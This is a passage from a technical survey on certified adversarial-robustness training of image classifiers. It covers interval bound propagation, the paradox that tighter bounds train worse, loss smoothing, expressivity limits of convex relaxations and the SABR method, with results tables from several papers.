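Since the IBP loss depends on these intervals, training has to shrink them. For linear networks, and under some assumptions about the weights and their gradients, Mao and colleagues proved that the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbation pushes the weights towards greater tightness. They also trained three-layer CIFAR-10 networks at many ℓ∞ radii. With IBP training, tightness rose with the radius, reaching 0.98 at a radius of 0.05 (about 13/255), while PGD training barely changed it.

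### What tight bounds cost

To make the bounds tight, training has to prevent the cancellation that IBP cannot account for. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for every input and every output, all the paths between them have the same sign, meaning that they all raise the output when the input rises or all lower it.

This restricts what the network can compute. Four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through a given hidden neuron, and each of the four weights involved lies on two of these paths. The product of the weights along all four paths therefore contains each weight squared, so it is positive. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the overall effect of its input on its output, so the product of the four overall effects is also positive. The signs of any three effects then determine the sign of the fourth.

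If brightening pixel A raises the scores for both cat and dog, and brightening pixel B raises the score for cat, then brightening B must also raise the score for dog. B therefore cannot serve as evidence for one and against the other. Such a network can still tell cats from dogs by how much each pixel raises the two scores. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² weight signs can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000.

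Trained networks contain zeros and ReLUs, and their tightness stays below 1, so the rule applies to them less strictly. But at a tightness of 0.98, they can depart from it only a little. IBP training also tends to deactivate neurons, which makes the bounds more precise but leaves less of the network in use.

The sign rule suggests why depth stops helping. A deeper network starts with much looser bounds, and many more paths have to agree in sign before those bounds become tight. In the experiment with 3 to 13 layers, the trained networks' tightness fell with depth to its lowest value at 7 layers, then rose again as certified accuracy on the training set dropped. Mao and colleagues conclude that the deepest networks' bounds stayed usable only because their weights were more strongly constrained, which left the networks less able to fit the images. The evidence is a correlation across depths,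 but it agrees with the theory and explains why the most popular network in this field has seven layers.

### Why width still helps

Width loosens the initial bounds much less than depth does, so training has less looseness to remove. A wide layer also has another advantage, which Mao and colleagues show with a simple reconstruction problem. If data with d coordinates vary in only k independent directions, a linear network can pass them through a layer of k neurons and recover every point exactly.

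The same compression enlarges boxes. If the k directions are random and d is much larger than k, IBP widens the box by a factor of about 0.64k, and even the optimal box grows by a factor of about √(2k/π). For k = 100, the box becomes about 64 times as wide with IBP and about 8 times as wide at best. Once the layer has d neurons, it can copy each coordinate, and the box doesn't grow. A layer that is wide enough for the data points may therefore be much too narrow for the boxes around them.

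Widening a fully connected network with six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. Both networks were trained with IBP on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The wider network's bounds were slightly looser, with a tightness of 0.803 compared with 0.871.

The gains were far smaller for CNN7, which is already wide. Mao and colleagues doubled its width at ℓ∞ 2/255 and trained it with SABR, a method that applies IBP only to a small box around an attacked image. Certified accuracy rose from 62.84% to 63.28%. On MNIST at ℓ∞ 0.3, quadrupling the width raised it from 93.38% to 93.85%. The researchers point out that several years of new methods brought improvements of about the same size. That is a fair defence, but the gains are still too small to expect a wider network to cure the underfitting.

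### Is tightness necessary for a proof?

Mao and colleagues also compared four training methods on a smaller network with four layers. COLT, the one not yet introduced, combines adversarial training with a bound that is more precise than IBP. The accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10:

| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Clean | Certified | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2 | not given | 0.001 |
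| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.009 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.182 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.803 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3 | not given | 0.007 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 26.7 | 0.057 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 31.2 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 31.0 | 0.977 |

At both radii, the tighter networks have lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, they also have lower certified accuracy, and COLT does best with a tightness below 0.01. A network can therefore be provably robust without tight interval bounds, as long as the verifier is more precise than IBP. Much of IBP's poor fit at this radius seems to result from its own bound rather than from provable robustness itself.

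At 8/255, the two methods with tight bounds certify more images than COLT, so the constraint appears to help more than it hurts there. Mao and colleagues found a similar difference between small and large radii in CTBENCH, which covers more methods and uses the larger CNN7. At small radii, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose. At large radii, all the networks had much tighter bounds, and there was no clear relationship between tightness and certified accuracy.

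### What test figures add

CTBENCH certifies only test images, so it doesn't report certified accuracy on training data, but it does show how much of the missing accuracy is due to the verifier. The table extends the earlier comparison of IBP and PGD training to three more settings and gives test accuracies in percent for CNN7. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training than plain PGD.

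| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP clean | IBP certified | IBP attacked | PGD clean | PGD attacked | EDAC attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 98.87 | 98.26 | 98.27 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 98.95 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 98.54 | 93.80 | 94.30 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 95.02 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 72.42 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 | 78.71 | 35.93 | 42.48 |
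| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 26.77 | 19.82 | 19.84 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 33.16 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP-trained network has no proof of correct classification under attack for 64.72% of the test images. It misclassifies 51.49% even without an attack, so ordinary classification errors account for about four-fifths of the unproven images. Attacks succeed on another 13.03%. Only 0.20% remain undecided, so a perfect verifier would barely help.

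The PGD-trained network has nearly the same attacked accuracy, but it misclassifies only 21.29% of the unaltered images, and attacks succeed on another 42.78%. Both networks have the same architecture, so CNN7 has enough capacity to classify far more unaltered images correctly than it does after IBP training. EDAC's attacked accuracy of 42.48% suggests that CNN7 could also be more robust, although a stronger attack might lower that figure.

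On MNIST at radius 0.1, certified training barely reduces accuracy. Ordinary training reaches 99.50% clean accuracy, MTL-IBP reaches 99.18%, and the best certified accuracy of any method is 98.52%. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the network having enough capacity for the task. But handwritten digits are also much easier to tell apart than photographs, so the comparison can't show whether capacity or the easier task explains the result. With the same dataset and architecture, certified accuracy drops to about 94% at radius 0.3, so whether the capacity is sufficient also depends on the radius.

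A side experiment in CTBENCH gives indirect evidence of fit by adding an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, which should help a network that overfits its training images and harm one that underfits them. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, a small penalty lowered the certified accuracy of IBP training from 35.28% to 34.36%, a drop well beyond the standard deviation of 0.28 points across three training runs. The best settings for all six certified methods at this radius used no penalty. At 2/255, the same penalty raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.68 points. These results suggest that plain IBP training underfits at 8/255, but they are inconclusive at 2/255.

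Mao and colleagues tuned the penalty to make the network's training and test performance roughly equal. If the two were roughly equal at 8/255, the network would also lack a proof for about two-thirds of its training images. This is an inference from test results, and one certification run on the training set would check it.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. CTBENCH counts how many of the six certified methods succeed on each CIFAR-10 test image. At 8/255, all six failed to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 images. If their failures were independent, this number would be about 766. Some images seem to be hard for every method built on interval bounds.

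Better tuning hasn't changed the results much at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for four methods and compared the trade-offs each one allows between clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, they raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a variant with a more precise bound at the last layer, by nearly 6 points over the best published result, so some of its apparent weakness was due to poor tuning. At 8/255, all four methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP was still among the best choices when clean accuracy is the priority. These comparisons use test accuracy and somewhat overstate it, because Kaulen and colleagues, like most of the field, tuned on the test set. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method.

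### Certified and adversarial training side by side

IBP belongs to a family of methods called convex relaxations, which replace the set of outputs a network can produce with a larger, simpler set. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares four such methods with adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. The paper evaluates every network by attacking it with AutoAttack instead of certifying it, so a loose verifier cannot explain the differences. For the image datasets, it reports only test errors.

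Adversarial training usually had the lower error, with and without an attack. These are the CIFAR-10 errors under attack, in percent. COAP is the tightest relaxation of the four, and Fast-IBP is IBP with a shorter training schedule.

| Norm and radius | Adversarial training | Best certified method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 37.8 | 42.7 (COAP) | 4.9 |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 50.6 | 58.5 (Fast-IBP) | 7.9 |
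| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 69.8 | 67.3 (CROWN-IBP) | −2.5 |
| ℓ2 9/255 | 21.7 | 23.3 (COAP) | 1.6 |
| ℓ2 18/255 | 24.6 | 31.6 (COAP) | 7.0 |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 29.8 | 44.7 (COAP) | 14.9 |
| ℓ2 72/255 | 38.6 | 63.0 (COAP) | 24.4 |

Test results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255 reveal underfitting. CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP both had an error of 90.0%, with and without an attack. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gives the same answer for every image has this error. An attack can't change the answers of such a network, which has almost certainly learned nothing from its training images either.

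De Bartolomeis and colleagues identify three factors that widen the gap between the two kinds of training. One is the perturbation radius, as seen in the ℓ2 rows but not in the ℓ∞ rows, where certified training overtakes adversarial training at 8/255. Another is the shape of the set of allowed perturbations. The gap grows when that set includes directions closer to the shortest path across the boundary between two classes. The researchers varied this by allowing perturbations only along a limited number of random directions and then adding more. On CIFAR-10, the gap reached 15 points in clean error and 5 points in error under attack.

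The remaining factor is the margin of the data, or the smallest distance between two examples of different classes. The margin is hard to change in photographs, so the experiment used artificial data in which each class lies on its own sphere, one inside the other. Bringing the spheres closer together widened the gap to as much as 30 percentage points in clean error and 35 under attack. The training set had only 500 examples, but they were in just ten dimensions, and adversarial training did much better on the same examples. A shortage of data therefore probably doesn't explain why certified training failed here.

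They propose unstable neurons as the explanation. A neuron is unstable for an image if its lower bound is negative and its upper bound is positive, so the bounds don't determine whether the ReLU is on or off. Convex relaxations are much looser for unstable neurons than for stable ones. Larger radii and smaller margins require a more intricate boundary between the classes, which takes more linear pieces and leaves more neurons unstable near the training points. The relaxed set can then cross the correct boundary, in which case the training loss penalises the network for perturbations that no attacker could make, and the network becomes too constrained to fit the data.

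The number of unstable neurons during training rose with all three factors. But De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change that number while holding everything else fixed, so they haven't shown that it causes the gap. Results in CTBENCH also suggest that fewer unstable neurons aren't always better. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255, Mao and colleagues estimate that at least 0.97% of neurons are unstable in the IBP-trained network and at least 1.53% in the one trained with MTL-IBP, yet the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is more than 8 points higher. A network may need some unstable neurons to fit its training images at all, and IBP training may remove too many of them.

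## Why is a provable bound hard to minimise, even on the training set?

At large perturbation radii, training on a tighter bound than IBP's usually gives a worse network, even though IBP's loose intervals seem to explain much of its poor fit. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, and it is the main reason to think that certified training has an optimisation problem.

### Tighter bounds, worse networks

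Most of the tighter relaxations give each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input, instead of two numbers. In the x − x example, the two copies are then the same function, so they cancel exactly. Unstable neurons, whose value v can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, still cause some looseness. For these, the relaxation bounds the ReLU from above with a straight line from 0 at v = l to u at v = u, which passes above the bend.

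The relaxations differ mainly in how they bound the ReLU from below:

- CAP (the COAP of the earlier comparison with adversarial training) uses a line through the origin, parallel to the upper one.
- CROWN uses either 0 or v, whichever leaves less area between the two lines.
- CROWN-IBP uses plain intervals for the inner layers and CROWN only for the final output.
- hBox treats linear layers and stable neurons exactly and uses plain intervals for unstable neurons.

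Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained small convolutional networks on each bound. They scored each bound's tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network by the area under its curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a higher score means a tighter bound. The accuracies are percentages of test images.

| Bound | Tightness score | Certified, MNIST ℓ∞ 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ 8/255 |
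|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| CAP | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | ran out of memory |

The hBox result is the most puzzling, because on any given network hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. The weights with the highest possible certified accuracy under IBP would have at least the same certified accuracy under hBox. With a perfect optimiser, hBox could therefore never do worse than IBP, yet it did worse in all six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tried.

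The table gives test accuracy, so poor generalisation could explain part of the difference. Training losses are better evidence here, because the argument is about the training images. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) recorded these losses on CIFAR-10 while gradually raising the ℓ∞ radius to 8/255. At the start, the loss was 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for CAP. By the end, IBP had the lowest loss of the three, so the tighter bounds did worse even on the training set.

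### A rougher loss surface

Lee and colleagues attribute this to how smoothly the loss changes with the weights. Gradient descent uses the slope at the current weights to choose the next step, which works well only if the slope stays similar after it. They measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction, and how far each gradient differed from the previous one in length and direction. IBP's loss varied little throughout training. CAP's gradients were least stable early on, and CROWN-IBP's midway through.

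A network with one weight shows how this happens. Let y = 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x can be anything in [−1, 1] and w is the weight being trained. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and IBP computes this exactly. CAP gives a lower bound of (w² + 1)/2. The gradient of that bound is w, so it has opposite signs at w = −0.5 and w = 0.5, although the true minimum is 1 at both.

In a full network, a linear relaxation bounds each wrong class's score, relative to the correct one, by a function g·x + b. Its maximum over an ℓ∞ ball is

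g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. Both g and b depend on the weights. Lee and colleagues proved a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two sets of weights. Two of the three terms in that limit come from changes in g, and one of these grows in proportion to ε. In IBP, g is always zero, so both terms vanish. The result is only an upper limit on roughness, but it fits the observation that tight bounds cause more trouble at larger radii.

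They then designed a bound to be both tight and smooth. It resembles CROWN-IBP, but they choose the slopes of the lower lines with one gradient step that tightens the bound. This step tends to set many slopes to zero, which makes g smoother. The table gives certified test accuracy for their smaller CIFAR-10 network, in percent.

| ℓ∞ radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
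| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
| 6/255 | 31.21 | 28.96 | 30.97 | 33.10 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

The paradox does not appear at 2/255, where CAP beats IBP by almost 7 points. IBP overtakes CROWN-IBP at 4/255 and CAP at 6/255. The new bound does best from 4/255 up, which supports the smoothness explanation, but its lead over IBP is less than 2 points at each of these radii. Smoothness alone is not enough. Setting the lower slopes of all unstable neurons to zero made the loss smoother but the bound looser, and this version performed worse.

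### Jumps in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues describe a more drastic defect. Some bounds jump when a weight changes by a tiny amount. In the one-weight network, CROWN uses one of two lower lines. If w is at most 0, it uses the constant 0, and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is slightly above 0, it uses the line v, and the bound is w. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how training can fail. Suppose the bound is the loss. Starting at w = 0.5, gradient descent lowers w and the loss falls towards 0. If a step takes w below 0, the loss jumps to 1, and the earlier gradients don't reflect this jump. The slope is zero everywhere below 0, so training gets stuck there.

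hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. As w approaches 1 from below, both neurons are unstable, and hBox's lower bound approaches −2. At w = 1 they become stable, the copies cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

Jovanović and colleagues proved that the IBP and CAP losses never jump. They also looked for jumps during training by computing the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction. The hBox loss had many jumps early in training, when neurons were still switching between stable and unstable, and fewer later. The CROWN loss still had jumps later because many neurons stayed unstable.

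The paper's most controlled test started from IBP and deliberately loosened its bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. Other versions widened the intervals by at most ω, so they were strictly tighter, but the widening changed discontinuously as the bounds changed. These are the certified accuracies on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, in percent, averaged over four runs.

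| Widening ω | No jumps | Few jumps | More jumps | Most jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 |

An accuracy of 11.3% means that training failed completely. Small jumps did no harm, and a few larger ones did less harm than the tighter bound did good. Frequent large jumps made training fail even though the bound was tighter. This is good evidence that discontinuity can cause the failure, but not that it explains how each of the real relaxations performs.

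### Sensitivity to the weights

CAP has no jumps but still trains badly. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity, which they define by how complex the bound is as a function of the weights. They shift the first-layer weights by δ along the gradient and work out what kind of function of δ the final bounds can be.

The IBP and hBox bounds are piecewise linear, so their sensitivity is 1. CAP's lines have slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights. Each layer multiplies and adds such fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. The quadratic (w² + 1)/2 is the simplest case. With three linear layers of 100 neurons and ReLUs between them, the degree can reach 60,000 for CAP and CROWN and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. These are worst cases, and the actual curves may be much simpler.

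Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. In one small network, training on CAP's bound stopped early at a poor value, while training on IBP's bound reached a better one. But Jovanović and colleagues picked that network from many random ones because it showed the effect well.

Every relaxation tighter than IBP in their comparison has at least one of the two defects. hBox is discontinuous, CAP is highly sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both defects. This pattern matches the results, but it is weak evidence on its own because there are only five relaxations and they also differ in other ways. The researchers also systematically modified the relaxations to remove one defect at a time. Fixing one property often made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

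### When IBP training provably reaches zero error

IBP has the smoothest loss of these methods, but that doesn't guarantee that it can fit its training images. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that it can do so under strict conditions. Their network has two layers, with m randomly initialised hidden neurons and one output for two-class classification. Only the first layer is trained, by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training set has n examples with d coordinates each, and no allowed perturbation may make any two examples multiples of each other.

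With probability at least 1 − δ, every training example ends up with an IBP proof of correct classification if

ε < C₁ δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 n⁴) and √m > C₂ d^1.5 n⁴ / (δ²λ₀² − ε d^2.5 n⁴ / C₁).

C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the width or the radius. λ₀ measures how independently the network can adjust its outputs on different examples at the start of training, and it is small when some examples are hard to separate. (These conditions follow the last steps of the proof. The printed theorem has n³ in the radius condition and a plus sign in the width condition, which don't match those steps.) A further condition keeps most neurons from switching on or off during training:

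ε ≤ √(2d) R / log(ξ√(2πd/R)), with R = cδλ₀ / (d^1.5 n²).

R is the furthest any neuron's weights may move, ξ is a lower bound on the ℓ2 norm of the training inputs, and c is proportional to ξ.

A large enough width is sufficient in ordinary training but not in IBP training, where width has two opposing effects. Each neuron moves more slowly in a wider network, so the proof remains valid for a training time proportional to √m, where m is the width. But the intervals also start looser, so the upper bound on the initial IBP loss contains a term proportional to ε√m, and a higher initial loss takes longer to remove. Above a certain perturbation radius ε, the time needed grows faster with width than the time available, so extra width can't help the proof.

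For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, d^2.5 n⁴ is about 1.7 × 10²³, so the guarantee covers only radii many orders of magnitude smaller than those used in practice. The theorem doesn't establish whether training succeeds at larger radii.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on the digits 2 and 5 from MNIST, using a fixed radius for 70 epochs. At ℓ∞ 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted in their graphics card's memory. At larger radii, which they ran with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons, training ended in random guessing, with an error near 50%.

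This is direct evidence of underfitting, but suitable weights may still exist. Wang and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and did not raise the radius gradually, and both choices make IBP training harder. Jovanović and colleagues switched from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, to SGD. On a five-layer fully connected MNIST network at ℓ∞ 0.3, IBP's certified test accuracy fell from 74.0% to 23.8%. The architecture, the bound and the data were the same, so better weights existed and SGD did not find them. On a convolutional network, accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 83.3%.

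### Gradual schedules and better starting weights

Nearly all certified training now begins with a ramp-up, in which the radius starts at zero and rises over many epochs. The idea is that weights that are robust at a small radius are a good starting point for a slightly larger one. This works only if the two problems are similar enough. Lee and colleagues proved that a step at the current radius reduces the loss at the final radius by an amount that depends on the angle between the two gradients, and that high curvature reduces this progress further. They suggest that tight bounds fit the small radii so well that training settles in a region from which it can't reach good weights for the final radius.

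Lee and colleagues used a ramp-up in all the runs they compared, so their results don't show how much it helps. The evidence is clearer for changing the bound along with the radius. The usual CROWN-IBP recipe starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and gradually replaces it with IBP's. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, Jovanović and colleagues measured 30.3% certified accuracy with this recipe, 24.3% with the CROWN-IBP bound alone and 29.0% with IBP alone. At 2/255, however, Lee and colleagues report 47.74% with the switch to IBP and 53.78% without it, which again fits the pattern that tightness matters most at small radii.

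*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi et al., 2021) addresses the start of training. Its initialisation keeps intervals from growing from layer to layer. It adds batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of images, and regularisers that penalise loose bounds and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

The initialisation and schedule of Shi and colleagues mainly make training faster. Jovanović and colleagues, following earlier practice, trained IBP on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs. Balauca and colleagues used Shi and colleagues' initialisation and schedule and needed only 160. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the certified accuracies were 29.0% and 29.1% respectively, though the networks and verifiers differed.

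Jovanović and colleagues also tested the initialisation alone, keeping their long schedule. On the fully connected MNIST network, IBP reached 67.6% with the initialisation and averaged 70.7% over ten runs without it, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. On the convolutional network, it reached 85.8% with the initialisation and 86.1% without. The initialisation therefore had no clear benefit on its own when training was long. It didn't remove the paradox either, because IBP still beat the tighter bounds in all four settings where Balauca and colleagues trained a small network with ordinary gradients.

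### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues tried to repair the loss surface directly. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over random changes to them:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + ν), with each entry of ν drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Averaging replaces jumps in the loss with slopes. For any loss that doesn't grow too fast, the smoothed version is continuous and infinitely differentiable, and its local minima are less sharp. The effect depends heavily on σ. In a small convolutional network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that almost no slope remained.

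The average cannot be computed exactly, so PGPE and RGS estimate its gradient. PGPE computes the loss at pairs of points θ + ν and θ − ν and uses the differences, so it needs no gradient of the bound. It used 256 samples per step and took more than a week on eight graphics cards for some runs. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two nearby points, which only doubles the computation. It lacks PGPE's guarantee, because a gradient computed on either side of a jump contains no information about the jump.

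The table gives certified test accuracy for a three-layer network, in percent, with the same strong verifier throughout.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

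With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, so the paradox disappears. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, and at 8/255 all of it does, because CROWN loses accuracy too. PGPE gives noisy gradients, and its runs started from adversarially trained weights. These have very loose interval bounds, which may have put IBP at a disadvantage. CROWN's rise of almost 8 points on MNIST at 0.3 is more convincing. The largest gain was on an even smaller network with about 1,100 weights, where PGPE's samples cover more of the possible directions. There, CROWN's certified accuracy at 0.1 rose from 68.47% to 85.00%, above IBP's 82.46%.

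RGS made it practical to train larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255, a five-layer network reached 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. Most of the gain over IBP therefore came from the tighter bound, and smoothing added less than 2 points. A wider version with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34%, compared with 55.99% for a CNN7 with 17.2 million weights trained with IBP. Much of the apparent shortage of capacity at this radius therefore comes from using IBP's bound. Training CNN7 on CROWN's bound still required too much computation.

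### Could the bounds themselves be the limit?

Better optimisation can't help if no network of the given size both classifies the images well and has tight enough bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues studied a strict form of this problem in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), asking which functions can be written as a ReLU network for which the relaxation gives the exact output range on every box of inputs.

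A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], each term lies in [0, 1], so IBP gives an upper bound of 2, while the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation, the tightest one that treats each neuron separately, bounds ReLU(x) above by the line (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) by (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. Earlier work had proved that no ReLU network for |x| is exact under IBP. With a single input, IBP can be exact for any piecewise-linear function that only rises or only falls. The triangle relaxation, and CROWN with a fixed choice of lower line, can also be exact for any convex one.

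With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for a function as simple as max(x, y). The natural network computes y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the difference x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the relaxation's upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, and the upper bound on the whole output is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this is 3/2, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues show that no finite network for this function gives exact bounds, because near some point where x = y it can be replaced by a network with a single ReLU of this form without loosening the bound, and that network is not exact.

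Classification only needs the correct class to score highest everywhere in the ball, however, so the bounds don't have to be exact. An earlier theorem, also by Baader and colleagues, guarantees that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within that error of the true range. There is therefore no absolute barrier to certified training with IBP. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the network, so a particular architecture such as CNN7 may still be too small.

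A limit on representation also cannot explain why hBox loses to IBP, because hBox certifies everything that IBP certifies, so the failure must come from the search. IBP's poor fit could come from either the search or a limit on representation, and the sign restrictions described earlier do limit what a tightly bounded network of a given size can compute.

The two explanations also overlap. A convex function of one input with 11 straight segments has 10 corners. A network can build it from a linear part and one ReLU per corner, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Baader and colleagues proved that all 1,024 are exact under the triangle relaxation, but only one network of a closely related form is exact under CROWN with its lower line fixed at 0. Both relaxations therefore allow an exact network for the function, but CROWN, the looser one, leaves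 far fewer for training to find. Baader and colleagues therefore expect tighter bounds to give better networks if someone can solve the optimisation problems.

Even tighter relaxations consider several neurons together. These can be exact for every piecewise-linear function of one input. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they are incomplete in general, meaning that they can't prove some true properties however much computation they use. They become complete if the verifier may rewrite the network into an equivalent one or split the inputs into smaller convex regions.

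An experiment on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 shows both kinds of limit. Balauca and colleagues trained the five-layer network on CROWN's bound with RGS and got a certified accuracy of 25.25%. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised this to 29.25%. Training from the default initialisation had missed these better weights, which is an optimisation failure. But the IBP-trained weights had already reached 29.12%, so training on the tighter bound added only 0.13 points, and the best method they tried on this network reached only 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii make so many neurons unstable that only strong regularisation keeps the network certifiable. With IBP, the larger CNN7 reaches 35.28% at this radius, so part of the limit at about 29% comes from the size of the network.

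## What happens when the training loss lies between the two?

IBP's loss is easy to optimise but too high, and losses from tighter bounds tend to train badly. The most successful methods since 2022 avoid this choice by applying IBP to only part of the problem and using an attack for the rest. The resulting estimate of the worst-case loss usually lies between the attack loss and the IBP loss. It can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove robustness. The final proofs are still valid because a verifier computes them separately after training.

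### Intervals on a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions). SABR first runs a PGD attack on the image. It then places a small box around the attacked image, moving the centre back just far enough to keep the whole box within the allowed perturbations, and computes the IBP loss on this small box instead of the full one.

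If a pixel has brightness 100 and the perturbation radius is 8, the allowed range is [92, 108]. Suppose the small box has radius 2 and the attack raises the pixel to 108. SABR moves the centre to 106 so that the box, [104, 108], stays within the allowed range. The ratio of the small radius to the full one is λ, here 0.25. At λ = 1, SABR is ordinary IBP training. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a single point and SABR becomes adversarial training.

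Because of the ReLUs, shrinking the input box by some factor shrinks the output box by a larger factor. For a neuron whose interval is centred at −1, a radius of 0.5 gives the interval [−1.5, −0.5], which the ReLU maps to exactly 0. A radius of 2 gives [−3, 1], which becomes [0, 1]. With a radius of 4, the output is [0, 3], so doubling the radius has tripled the output width. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius grows faster than proportionally whenever interval centres are more often negative than positive, as they observed in trained networks.

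They also measured how well each training loss agrees with the goal of classifying images correctly. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradient of each method's loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean images (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). The average was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05. An IBP update therefore does less to improve the fit to clean images, which helps explain why IBP-trained networks underfit. On clean images, 35.9% of the SABR network's neurons were active, compared with 26.2% after IBP training and 36.5% after PGD training.

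A smaller box helps only if the final verifier is strong enough. Müller and colleagues varied λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and certified the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with three verifiers. At λ = 1, the verifiers gave similar results. As λ fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, but the accuracy that IBP could certify dropped quickly. The most precise verifier, which splits undecided cases into easier ones, certified more images until λ became very small, then fewer. This is better evidence than a comparison between methods because only λ changed between networks.

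### Intervals in the first layers

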